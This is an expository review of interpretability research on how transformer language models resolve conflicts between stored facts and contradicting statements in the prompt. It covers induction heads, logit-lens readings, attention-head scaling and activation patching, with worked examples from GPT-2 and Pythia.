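# Recall versus copying: how language models choose between a stored fact and a contradicting statement in the prompt

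## Recall, copying and the prompts that set them against each other

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, until those predictions fit a very large body of text. In the process, the weights come to store facts, which researchers call parametric knowledge. A model that has stored who developed the iPhone gives "Apple" a high probability after the words "iPhone was developed by". But if the prompt first states that Google developed the iPhone, the model could produce either name. Recall is producing an answer from parametric knowledge, and copying is producing a word because it appears in the prompt.

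Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, set recall against copying with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Here "Apple" is the factual token and "Google" is the counterfactual token. The subject positions are where "iPhone" appears, and the attribute position is where "Google" appears.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, including GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In GPT-2 small, the version that appears most often in this research, a vector has 768 numbers and the stack has twelve layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens to each vector on the way as a running sum, which they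 call the residual stream. Every layer reads the current sum, computes something from it and adds the result back in. No layer overwrites the sum, although a later layer can cancel an earlier one by adding its negative. Layer *l* performs the update

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where *a* is the output of the layer's attention block and *m* the output of its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, an ordinary feed-forward network).

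The MLP block computes an addition to the vector at each position, such as "iPhone", using only that vector. Only attention moves information between positions, and it does so only from earlier tokens to later ones. An attention block contains several heads, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. Each head computes how much weight to place on each position up to its own, and it "attends" to a position when that weight is large. Separately, it applies a fixed transformation to the vectors at those positions, then adds the weighted result to the stream at the receiving position. Researchers name heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10.

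The prediction comes from the last position, which in the running example is the second "by". An unembedding matrix converts the finished vector there into a score, the logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. A function called softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides by their total to give probabilities. For any two tokens, only the gap between their logits matters:

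P(Google) / P(Apple) = exp(logit(Google) − logit(Apple))

A gap of 2 in favour of "Google" makes it about seven times as probable as "Apple".

### How a stored fact reaches the output

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a fact enters this computation. They ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) three times on each of 1,000 factual prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, which made the model less likely to predict "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run, then measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered.

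The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Resetting a single vector at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, restored 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues reset only the MLP outputs at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts while processing the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers carries the result to the end of the prompt. Their editing method, ROME, supports the claim about MLP blocks, since they could make the model place the Space Needle in Paris by rewriting the weights of one middle MLP layer.

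*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the path. It studies GPT-2 XL and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, each on about 1,200 queries that the model already answered correctly, and divides recall into three steps.

First, early MLP layers enrich the subject by adding information about many related things to the vector at the subject's last token. For "iPhone", one would expect traces of phones, software and Apple together. To measure this, Geva and colleagues projected the vector onto the vocabulary and checked how many of the fifty highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers, close to half did. Switching off the early MLP blocks cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

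Next, the relation, here "was developed by", reaches the last position. The evidence is a knockout experiment in which the researchers blocked the last position from attending to chosen words over a window of layers. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, while blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, with this larger effect coming in later layers.

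In that later stage, the third step, attention extracts the attribute. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, at least one attention block's update to the last position had the model's final answer as its top-scoring token, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. The heads also had to select the answer, because it ranked only about thousandth, on average, in the subject's own vector just before extraction. In about 30% of the extraction events, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights mapped the subject's tokens to the attribute, so some of the stored knowledge sits in the attention heads themselves.

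The two studies emphasize different MLP layers, middle in one and early in the other, and ROME's success does not show which is right. Geva and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Peter Hase and co-workers, who changed facts by editing layers other than the ones where tracing had located them. The final step is also disputed. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue that for "the capital of France is" the heads mostly carry "France" to the last position, where a deep MLP block turns it into "Paris". They tested models from GPT-2 small to the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2, on products and their developers as well as capitals. But they also found a head in GPT-2 small, L9H8, that maps some countries to their capitals by itself, so the disagreement is partly about how much each mechanism contributes. This probably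 varies with the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early MLP layers in GPT-style models but finds factual associations concentrated more in attention in models built on Alibaba's Qwen. Geva's and Lv's groups agree that the path starts at the subject and that attention connects it to the last position.

### How a word in the prompt reaches the output

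Copying has a simpler explanation, at least in small models. Elhage and colleagues found that transformers with two attention layers and no MLP blocks develop attention heads that raise the logit of whatever token followed the current one earlier in the text. They named these induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the logit of "sat".

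The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer copies some information about each token into the position after it. In the running example, the position of "Google" therefore holds information that the previous token was "by". When the model reaches the second "by", the induction head compares that token with the information stored at earlier positions. The match is at "Google", the token after the earlier "by", so the head attends there and adds a vector to the last position that raises the logit of "Google".

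This procedure doesn't depend on who makes phones, so Olsson and colleagues test for it with repeated sequences of random tokens. They count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and increases that token's logit. Their evidence that such heads matter is causal for small models and, by their own assessment, mainly correlational for large ones. Later ablations strengthen the evidence somewhat. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their prediction of synthetic sequences to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A three-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*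 (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) traces how such a head forms during training in a simplified transformer and finds that three dimensions of the parameter space account for its emergence.

The "Redefine" prompt is a nearly ideal case for an induction head because it repeats the phrase "iPhone was developed by" word for word. Other conflict prompts lack this repetition. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) use a prompt with a statement that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about the capital marked "Q:" and an "A:" for the model to continue. "London" comes after "is", not "A:", so copying it requires looser matching than a literal match on the last token. Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads in large models also match similar contexts, but they have weaker evidence for this than for the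 rest of their case.

### What competition means

Ortu and colleagues describe a competition of mechanisms, in which recall and copying both operate on the same prompt and one comes to dominate the prediction. No separate component has to choose between them. The vector at the last position is the sum of what all the components have added there, so each logit is also a sum, apart from a rescaling just before the unembedding. Every head and MLP block adds a positive or negative amount to the logit of "Google" and another to that of "Apple". The token with the larger total is more probable, and in GPT-2 small that was the counterfactual token on 96% of the "Redefine" prompts.

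Suppose the copying heads add 9 to "Google" and 3 to "Apple", while the heads that read the subject add 1 to "Google" and 5 to "Apple". "Google" leads by 10 to 8. If one more head subtracts 3 from "Google" and leaves "Apple" unchanged, "Apple" leads by 8 to 7, even though that head supplied no information about Apple. A factual answer therefore doesn't prove that recall was strong, since weak copying can give the same result.

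So no single component has to compare the two answers and choose one. Such a component could still exist, because later layers take the output of earlier layers as input, and a head might respond to the conflict and change the computation that follows. The final sum is compatible with either arrangement, and only experiments on particular models can tell them apart.

### When copying is the right answer

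In the running example, it is doubtful whether "Apple" should count as a success and "Google" as a failure. "Redefine" invites the reader to treat the iPhone as a Google product for the moment, which would make "Google" the correct continuation. Ortu and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. They present an intervention that yields more factual answers as an improvement in factual recall, but elsewhere they describe a model that gives the factual token as "mistakenly" letting the factual mechanism dominate. GPT-2 was also trained to continue text, not to follow instructions, so "Redefine" may affect it as an instruction or merely as an odd first word. Finding out would require varying the word.

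Yu and colleagues drop the instruction and leave only a false claim followed by a question. They call this task ambiguous because the prompt has no instruction to accept the claim or to answer from general knowledge. They also point out that someone who corrects an outdated fact in the prompt wants the model to use the correction, while someone whose prompt contains text planted by an attacker (a prompt injection) wants the model to ignore it.

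The balance shifts towards copying when the prompt contains a retrieved passage. A system searches a collection of documents and places what it finds before the question, usually because the documents are newer or more specific than anything in the weights. The model is meant to answer from the passage, so if the passage is false, the answer will be false too, even though the copying worked as the system's designers intended.

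A dataset labels one of two words "factual", but facts change after the dataset is compiled, and some models never learned the listed answer. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) points out that in such tests, when the model did not know the original fact, the altered text does not necessarily conflict with its weights and may even agree with them.

### Where the prompts come from

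Current conflict prompts grew out of work on retrieved passages. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took question sets that paired each question with a passage containing its answer, then replaced that answer throughout the passage. One passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. When "Taiwan" replaced "Germany" in the passage, the model still answered "Germany". This method, called entity substitution, works on answers that are people, dates, numbers, organisations or places. The replacement can be an entity of the same type, of a deliberately wrong type, or of a chosen level of popularity. It can also be an alias of the original answer, which serves as a check because it creates no real conflict.

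They then counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage, and computed a memorization ratio

M = p(original) / (p(original) + p(substitute))

from the shares of the two answers. The models were versions of Google's T5, which Longpre and colleagues had further trained on question answering. A model trained on the Natural Questions set rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and it went back to the original answer in up to 20% of cases. With training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories, that figure reached 75%. The ratio also rose with model size, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Many answers were neither the original nor the substitute, a possibility that a comparison of two logits leaves out. Longpre and colleagues, unlike most who write about "factual" tokens, treat the passage as right and recall as the fault; they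 call it hallucination. Part of what they measured was memory of the question-answering training itself, because the original answer came back most often on questions that the model had seen there.

How often the retrieved text repeats an answer strongly affects whether the model gives it. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) substituted a different answer in varying shares of the passages given to a model that reads several at once. On questions from the NQ Open set, the model gave the original answer 67% of the time and the substitute 10% when a quarter of the passages were altered. When all of them were altered, the figures were 0% and 68%. The model had kept giving the original answer mainly because other passages still contained it.

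Substituting entities makes passages read less naturally. In the study by Longpre and colleagues, human raters judged 98% of the original passages fluent, compared with 84% of those with a same-type replacement and 16% of those with a wrong-type one. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* calls entity substitution the most popular approach to testing conflicts, but also notes that damaged grammar can by itself lower a model's performance.

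The "Redefine" prompts take their facts from COUNTERFACT, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test whether ROME had changed a fact in the weights or had only made the model repeat a target word. Each of the 21,919 records contains a subject, a relation, the true answer and a false one, such as "medicine" for Pierre Curie's area of work. The facts and sentence templates come from an earlier collection called ParaRel, whose entities all have entries in the public database Wikidata. The false answer is one that ParaRel lists for the same relation with another subject, so it is a plausible kind of answer. Each record also has two paraphrases of the prompt and around ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, which are used to detect edits that affect those subjects too.

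COUNTERFACT supplies false answers for model-editing methods to write into a model's weights. Ortu and colleagues instead put the false answer in a statement in the prompt, then repeated the statement's subject and relation with the last word left blank. They kept only facts that have single-token answers and that the model completes correctly without the false statement, and drew ten thousand test prompts at random. They report a pool of 219,180, about ten times the number of records in COUNTERFACT, so the pool cannot consist of distinct records. The selection ensures that the model has a stored answer for the prompt to contradict, but it excludes facts the model does not know and answers longer than one token.

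## Logit inspection and attention modification

Ortu and colleagues use logit inspection to measure what each head and MLP block adds to the logits of "Google" and "Apple". They then use attention modification to change a few chosen attention values while the model runs and see whether the answer changes.

### Reading a vector as a prediction

Logit inspection takes the residual stream after any layer, x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l), and converts it to logits as the model does with the finished vector, by normalising it and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, W_U:

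logits = W_U · norm(x(l))

W_U holds one vector for each token, and the logit of "Google" is the dot product of that token's vector with the normalised stream. The normalisation subtracts the mean of the numbers in x, divides by their standard deviation and applies fixed weights learned in training.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this projection in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT* and named it the logit lens. In the largest GPT-2 model, the middle layers often gave sensible predictions that moved towards the final one. For example, partway through the word "autoregressive", the model's early prediction was "autoreceptor".

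The architecture doesn't guarantee that middle layers will be readable in this way. A layer could rotate the whole vector and a later one could undo the rotation, leaving the output unchanged. The blog post suggests that this rarely happens because layers only add to the stream and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few drastic ones.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the model's real logits depend on x(l) plus everything the later layers add to it, and that the logit lens sets those additions to zero. A reading at layer 5 is therefore the prediction the model would make if it stopped there.

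### The margin of a layer, a block and a head

To compare the two candidate answers, Ortu and colleagues subtract one logit from the other:

Δ = logit(counterfactual) − logit(factual)

A positive margin favours copying "Google". A layer's margin is computed by projecting the whole stream x(l), so it includes everything earlier layers have added. A single block's margin is computed by projecting only what that block adds at the last position, W_U·a(l) for attention or W_U·m(l) for the MLP. If a block adds 2 to the logit of "Google" and 0.5 to that of "Apple", its margin is 1.5.

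Ortu and colleagues write the block and head projections without the normalisation. If each output were normalised separately, each would have its own divisor, and the contributions would no longer sum to the final logits. The exact contribution is divided by the standard deviation of the finished vector, which is the same for every component on a given prompt. Omitting this division preserves the signs and relative sizes of the contributions on that prompt, provided that W_U already includes the normalisation's learned weights, but the results are on a different scale from the final logits.

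An attention block's margin splits further into the margins of its heads. In GPT-2 small, each of the twelve heads produces 64 numbers. The standard code joins them into one list of 768 and multiplies the list by a 768-by-768 output matrix, which makes the heads look inseparable. Yu and colleagues explain in an appendix why they are not. One can cut the matrix into twelve slices, multiply each head's 64 numbers by its own slice, and add up the results:

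a(l) = o(1) + o(2) + … + o(12) + bias

Here o(h) is the output of head h, and the bias is a fixed vector that is not part of any head's output. Multiplying by W_U preserves sums, so the block's margin is the sum of the twelve head margins plus a constant. Yu and colleagues use the same calculation to compare all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b, a 1.4-billion-parameter model released by the research group EleutherAI.

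A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to. The head computes a value vector from the stream at each position, weights it by the attention paid to that position, and passes the total through its output slice. The order of the last two operations doesn't affect the result, and McCormick (2025) argues that applying the attention weights last is conceptually clearer. The effect of one head on the logit of "Google" is then

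A(N,1)·g(1) + A(N,2)·g(2) + … + A(N,N)·g(N)

where N is the last position, A(N,j) is the attention it pays to position j, and g(j) is the effect that position j would have with an attention weight of one. A negative g at the attribute position means that the head lowers "Google" by looking at the word "Google".

### Two ways to scale a head

Attention modification multiplies one of these weights by a factor:

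A(i,j) ← α · A(i,j)

Ortu and colleagues set i to the last position and j to the attribute position. They make the change after the softmax has turned the head's raw attention scores into weights that sum to one. Suppose the head places 0.6 of its attention on "Google" and 0.4 on everything else. Multiplying the weight on "Google" by α = 5 raises it to 3.0 and leaves the others unchanged, so the row now sums to 3.4. If they had instead raised the score for "Google" before the softmax, by enough to multiply its odds by five, its weight would have been about 0.88 and the other weights would have shrunk to a total of 0.12. The weight could never exceed one, so this head could not have strengthened its effect fivefold. Ortu and colleagues tried α values of 2, 5, 10 and 100, looking for the highest rate of factual answers, and chose 5 for both GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B.

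Yu and colleagues instead multiply a head's value vectors, which scales everything the head writes. This matters when a head attends to more than one position. For example, a head might subtract 1 from the logit of "Google" by attending to the attribute position and add 0.4 to the logit of "Apple" by attending to the subject. Multiplying the attention to the attribute position by 5 changes the −1 to −5 and leaves the 0.4 alone, while multiplying the value vectors by 5 changes both, to −5 and +2. Multiplying the value vectors also changes what the head writes at earlier positions in the prompt, which later layers may read. Yu and colleagues also try negative factors. For one head in Pythia-1.4b they choose −0.7, which reverses the head's output and reduces it to 70% of its original size.

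Researchers use the word "ablation" inconsistently for these changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as setting activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output, to zero. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), a replication of Ortu's study, uses the word both for setting α to 5 in one model, which strengthens a head's effect, and for setting α to 0 in another, which switches a head off. The difference is easy to miss because strengthening a head that lowers "Google" and removing a head that raises it both favour "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues removed the two GPT-2 heads described as "ablated" in the replication, factual answers became rarer.

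### A worked example

In an invented example, "Google" has a logit of 13, "Apple" has 10 and the strongest other word has 9.5. The 13 already includes a reduction of 1 from a head that attends to the attribute position. With α = 5, that head reduces the logit by 5 instead, so "Google" falls to 9.

| Token | Logit at α = 1 | Logit at α = 5 | At α = 5, with a stronger other word |
|---|---|---|---|
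| "Google" (counterfactual) | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| "Apple" (factual) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Another word | 9.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 |

At α = 5, "Apple" becomes the top answer although its logit has not changed. Its probability among these three words rises from about 5% to 51% only because its main rival, "Google", has become less likely. "Apple" overtakes "Google" when α passes 4. At α = 2, "Google" would still lead by 12 to 10, so counting only the top answers would show no effect.

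In the last column, the other word starts at 10.5, above "Apple" but below "Google". Once "Google" falls below it, the model outputs that word. A score that compares only "Apple" with "Google" would still count this as a success for recall. Dotsinski and colleagues saw this outcome with prompts that ask a question after the false statement. They had kept only prompts on which GPT-2 small gave one of the two expected answers. After they boosted the two heads, the model gave some other word on more than 1,300 of the 4,329 prompts.

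The arithmetic assumes that the head's output goes straight to the logits. In a real model, changing a head in layer 10 also alters the input to that layer's MLP block and to all of layer 11, which may then raise or lower either answer's logit. Some later components partly offset the change, which researchers call self-repair. The example also ignores normalisation. A much larger head output changes the standard deviation by which the model divides the finished vector, which stretches or shrinks all the gaps between logits together.

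These omissions probably matter when α is large. If the simple arithmetic held throughout, multiplying by 10 or 100 should have made "Apple" beat "Google" at least about as often as multiplying by 5 did, but Ortu and colleagues got their best result with 5.

### Where the readings mislead

The logit lens is least reliable in early layers, and in some models it fails in most layers. Belrose and colleagues found no plausible predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often just the input word. Model size alone cannot explain these failures, since OPT-125M is about the same size as GPT-2 small.

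Even where the output looks sensible, the lens can favour certain tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues compared the lens's average predictions over many texts with the model's average final predictions, and in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the final predictions of Pythia-160M and the far larger Pythia-12B differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. An early margin in favour of "Google" could therefore reflect a general bias towards that word. Averaging over many prompts would cancel some of this bias if each name were the true answer as often as the false one.

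Their remedy, the tuned lens, corrects the vector before projecting it:

TunedLens(x(l)) = LogitLens(T(l)·x(l) + c(l))

The matrix T(l) and the vector c(l) convert the coordinates of layer l into those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues learn a separate pair for each layer without changing the model's weights. They train each pair to match the model's own final distribution, regardless of which answer is true. Training a full set takes less than an hour on eight A40 GPUs. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and had much less bias.

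A learned translation might use features that the model does not, so Belrose and colleagues tested for this by intervention. They found the directions in the residual stream that most affected the tuned lens, erased them one at a time and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, which is good evidence that both depend on similar features. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest trying the tuned lens on Llama 3.1 8B, where the early readings were weak.

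The early-layer problem matters less for a head's output at the last position, which enters the final sum unchanged, so the head's direct contribution can be calculated even in layer 2. A reading at the subject or attribute position lacks this justification, because information there can affect the answer only after an attention head has transformed it and moved it to the end of the prompt. A high logit for "Apple" at "iPhone" suggests that the fact is available there, but it doesn't measure what the position contributes to the answer. A low logit is only weak evidence that the information is absent. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", and at the second occurrence "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some representation of the word until then, in a form the lens did not reveal.

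Head margins also don't measure indirect effects. Copying by induction depends on two heads, but the earlier one may have a margin near zero because it acts at another position.

A margin doesn't show which answer's logit changed. A head has a margin of −2 if it adds 2 to "Apple", if it takes 2 from "Google", or if it takes 3 from "Google" and 1 from "Apple". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the individual logits for this reason, though they generally trust logit differences most. They add that damage to the whole model can look like an improvement when the model was confident in the wrong answer. But adding the same amount to every token's logit changes no probability, so a fall in "Google" matters only relative to the rest of the vocabulary. When Ortu and colleagues read the logits separately, L10H7 and L11H10 gave the counterfactual token −1.13 and −1.05, the lowest values of any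 head in GPT-2 small. Both heads also gave the factual token a lower value than the average for their layers, so their negative margins did not come from promoting it.

Attention modification has a different problem. It can set an attention weight to 3.0, which the softmax cannot produce, so later layers may receive vectors unlike any they received in training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that a wide range of interventions push activations outside the model's natural distribution, and cites experiments that multiply features by as much as 15. These shifts can be harmless, but they can also produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model doesn't ordinarily use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) builds test cases with known harmful interventions to score methods for detecting them. A rise in factual answers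 at α = 5 therefore shows that boosting a head can change the outcome, but establishing what the head ordinarily does requires separate evidence.

### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching replaces part of a model's computation with values from another prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, contrasts patching, which intervenes on the model's internal state, with the logit lens, which reads it. Patching needs two similar prompts, such as one stating that Microsoft developed the iPhone and another stating that Google did, each followed by "iPhone was developed by". The researcher runs the Microsoft prompt and saves one head's output at the last position, then runs the Google prompt with the saved output in place of the head's own. If "Microsoft" becomes more likely and "Google" less likely, the head was carrying the company's name. Because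 the change is measured at the model's final output, it includes any effects the head has through later layers. But this comparison cannot find a component that only signals that a company name should come next, since that signal is the same in both prompts.

Patching activations from a working run into a broken one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching in the other direction tests whether they are necessary for it. Suppose either of two heads can copy "Google" alone. Breaking one has no effect because the other still works, while restoring one in a broken run brings the copying back. If copying requires both heads, breaking either stops it, and restoring only one may have no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda use this contrast to argue that the two directions are not symmetric.

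They also prefer replacement values from a second prompt to random noise, which Meng and colleagues used to locate facts in GPT-2 XL. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model may still be able to give the right answer. Values from a real prompt also tend to stay closer to the model's normal range than zeros do. They can still interact with the rest of the run in unusual ways, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites work showing that these effects grow with the distance between the original and patched activations.

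Path patching narrows the intervention to a connection between two components. Suppose an early head raises the logit for "Google" and a later head lowers it. The later head might be responding to the early head's output, or it might be using "Google" from the prompt independently. Ordinary patching of the early head changes everything after it, so it cannot isolate that connection. Path patching changes only what the later head receives from the early one. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalizes this into a method for stating and testing claims about where a behaviour is located.

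*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a procedure for measuring a head's direct effect on a receiving component in GPT-2 small. The researchers run the original prompt with the chosen head's output taken from another prompt and every other head's output held at its original value. They record the resulting input to the receiving component and insert only that into a final run. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the head's direct effect on the logits. The MLP blocks recompute their outputs during this procedure, so the "direct" effect includes effects that pass through them, unlike a head's margin under logit inspection.

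## World capitals, from Pythia to thirty-one later models

Yu and colleagues applied head margins and head scaling to a single relation, the capital of a country. Their prompts follow the template "The capital of {country} is {city}. Q: What is the capital of {country}? A:", with a false city in the first sentence. They paired 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals, counting six alternative names, which gave 62,992 prompts. When a prompt paired Poland with London, they counted the model's written answer as memorised if it contained "Warsaw" and as in-context if it contained "London".

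### Frequent countries, frequent cities and larger models

The Pythia models suit this question because EleutherAI trained them on a public collection of text called the Pile. Yu and colleagues counted how many of its 210 million documents mentioned each country, each capital, and each country together with its capital. They sorted the names into ten bins by frequency, with about 25 countries and 6,200 prompts in each. Beijing was in the top bin, and Akrotiri and Dhekelia, a British territory on Cyprus, was in the bottom one. They also tested the GPT-2 models, using the Pile counts as a stand-in because OpenAI had not published the training text.

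The models recalled the memorised capital more often for more frequent countries. They copied the city in the false statement less often when that city was more frequent, so they copied "Beijing" less often than "Palikir", the capital of Micronesia. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters that Yu and colleagues tested, gave more memorised answers overall. The increase began with the most frequent countries and spread to rarer ones as the models grew.

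Missing knowledge could explain some of the results for countries and for model size. The prompts cover every country, whether or not the model had learned its capital, so a small model that answers "London" for an obscure territory may have had no stored capital to recall.

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) tests familiarity more widely, with 122 relations and six Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. It gives each entity a susceptibility score, which measures how much sentences placed before a question change the model's uncertainty about the answer. In Pythia-6.9B, the score fell as the entity and its answer appeared near each other more often in the Pile, but the rank correlation was only −0.23. Frequent pairs seldom scored high, while rare pairs ranged from very susceptible to hardly susceptible. For open questions, real entities were significantly less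 susceptible than invented ones in 73 of the 122 relations. This difference generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

Counting names in text is imprecise because a document can refer to Buffalo as "the city". *LMEnt* (2025) avoids much of this problem by training models on Wikipedia text in which each mention of an entity is labeled. In one test, a one-billion-parameter model received prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The model copied the false answer most often when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training. It also copied more often when the subject and the *false* answer had rarely appeared together, but this effect was weaker.

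The effect of the false answer may help explain why the Pythia models were less likely to copy frequent cities. Yu and colleagues counted how often London appears, both overall and with the United Kingdom, but not how often it appears with Poland. A frequent city probably shares more documents with every country than an obscure one does. The models could therefore copy "London" less often because of what they have learned about London and Poland together, and not only because "London" is frequent. Separating these two explanations would require cities that are equally frequent but differ in how often they appear with the queried country.

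The saved intermediate versions of the *LMEnt* model also show when the resistance develops. After the first 10,000 training steps, copying succeeded on 58% to 78% of prompts, depending on the group. After roughly one pass through the data, it succeeded much less often on the model's strong associations. For weaker ones, the success rate fell, partly recovered and then fell again towards the end of training.

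### Choosing one head and reversing it

To find the components responsible, Yu and colleagues computed every head's margin on 200 prompts for Pythia-1.4B, sampled evenly across the frequency bins. The model had given the memorised answer on half of these prompts and the in-context answer on the other half. In twenty examples that they plot separately, head margins ranged from −10, favouring the memorised answer, to +4, favouring the false one. The heads that stood out varied from prompt to prompt.

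They took the heads that pushed most consistently in one direction, multiplied each one's value vectors by a range of factors, and kept the head and factor that changed the most answers as intended. They selected a memory head, L15H7, and a context head in layer 19, for which the paper gives inconsistent numbers. The best factor for reducing recall through L15H7 was α = −0.7, which changed 86% of the memorised answers in the tuning sample to in-context ones.

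On the full set of prompts, this one change raised in-context answers from 26% to 86.2% (the abstract gives 88%) and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%. The full set tests the head on new combinations of country and city, but with the same template and relation that Yu and colleagues used to select the head.

A negative factor reverses a head's contribution instead of just removing it. Suppose L15H7 contributes −5 to the margin, favouring "Warsaw". Setting α to 0 would remove that contribution and move the margin by 5. Setting α to −0.7 turns the −5 into +3.5, which moves the margin by 8.5 and makes the head count against "Warsaw". The result shows that reversing L15H7 is enough to suppress recall on these prompts, but it overstates how much the model ordinarily depends on that head. Yu and colleagues found that L11H11 had a similar effect in another sample, so L15H7 is not the only head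 with this effect.

Pushing the model towards recall was harder. Scaling L15H7 up raised memorised answers only from 43% to 50%, and scaling the context head down also had a small effect. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention alone may not be enough because MLP layers hold much of the stored knowledge. Scaling the context head up reduced memorised answers by about 20% but increased in-context ones by only 12%, which means that many of the lost memorised answers did not become copies of the false city.

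Reversing L15H7 also removed the frequency effect, so common and rare countries gave nearly the same result. Scaling up the context head left the differences in place. This pattern would be expected if L15H7 carries frequent facts more strongly, making them harder to override by copying from the prompt. However, memorised answers had fallen to 4% overall, which left little variation for frequency to explain.

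The generated text suggests a second explanation for the intervention's effect. Before the intervention, 7,961 of the model's answers began with "The capital of", the country's name and "is". Afterwards 57,440 did, more than 90% of all answers, and 92% of those gave the false city. The model mostly repeated the prompt's whole opening sentence. Once the model has written "The capital of Poland is", an induction head can copy "London" by matching those words to the same words in the prompt. L15H7 may therefore affect how the model begins its answer as well as which city it favours. Yu and colleagues propose that weakening the head makes the model attend more to the prompt, and call for more experiments to test this.

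Many of the new in-context answers came from prompts on which the model had originally named neither city. These prompts made up 31% of the total, although elsewhere in the paper the two expected answers account for 80% or more. In 77% of these cases the model had repeated the country, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". According to the appendix, 83% of those repetitions became *memorised* answers after the intervention. That would be about a fifth of all prompts, which is impossible if only 4% of answers were memorised, so Yu and colleagues presumably meant "in-context".

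### Geography in the weights of L15H7

A head could favour "Warsaw" because it supports true statements in general or because it carries information about places. To find out which, Yu and colleagues examined the weights of L15H7 without running any prompt. Multiplying a head's value matrix by its output matrix gives a matrix that determines what the head writes when it attends to a given vector. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of directions, one that the head reads and one that it writes, ordered by strength. Multiplying a written direction by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it promotes.

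Many of the directions in L15H7 promoted geographical words. One gave "Italian", "Italy", "pasta" and "Naples", another "Greek" and "Athens", and another "Kansas", "Nebraska" and "Omaha". Others gave mostly pairs of capital letters. The layer-19 head gave punctuation and word fragments with no visible theme. Yu and colleagues judged the groups by eye and concluded that L15H7 promotes geographical information, not truth in general. However, this method identifies a head's subject only if it shows up in the words the head promotes. L11H11 had no such clear pattern, even though reversing it had a similar effect.

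They then used the same heads and factors on COUNTERFACT, which covers many relations besides capitals. Each prompt stated a false fact and then began a paraphrase of it, such as "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by". The intervention did not transfer. Memorised and in-context answers both became rarer, and more answers were neither.

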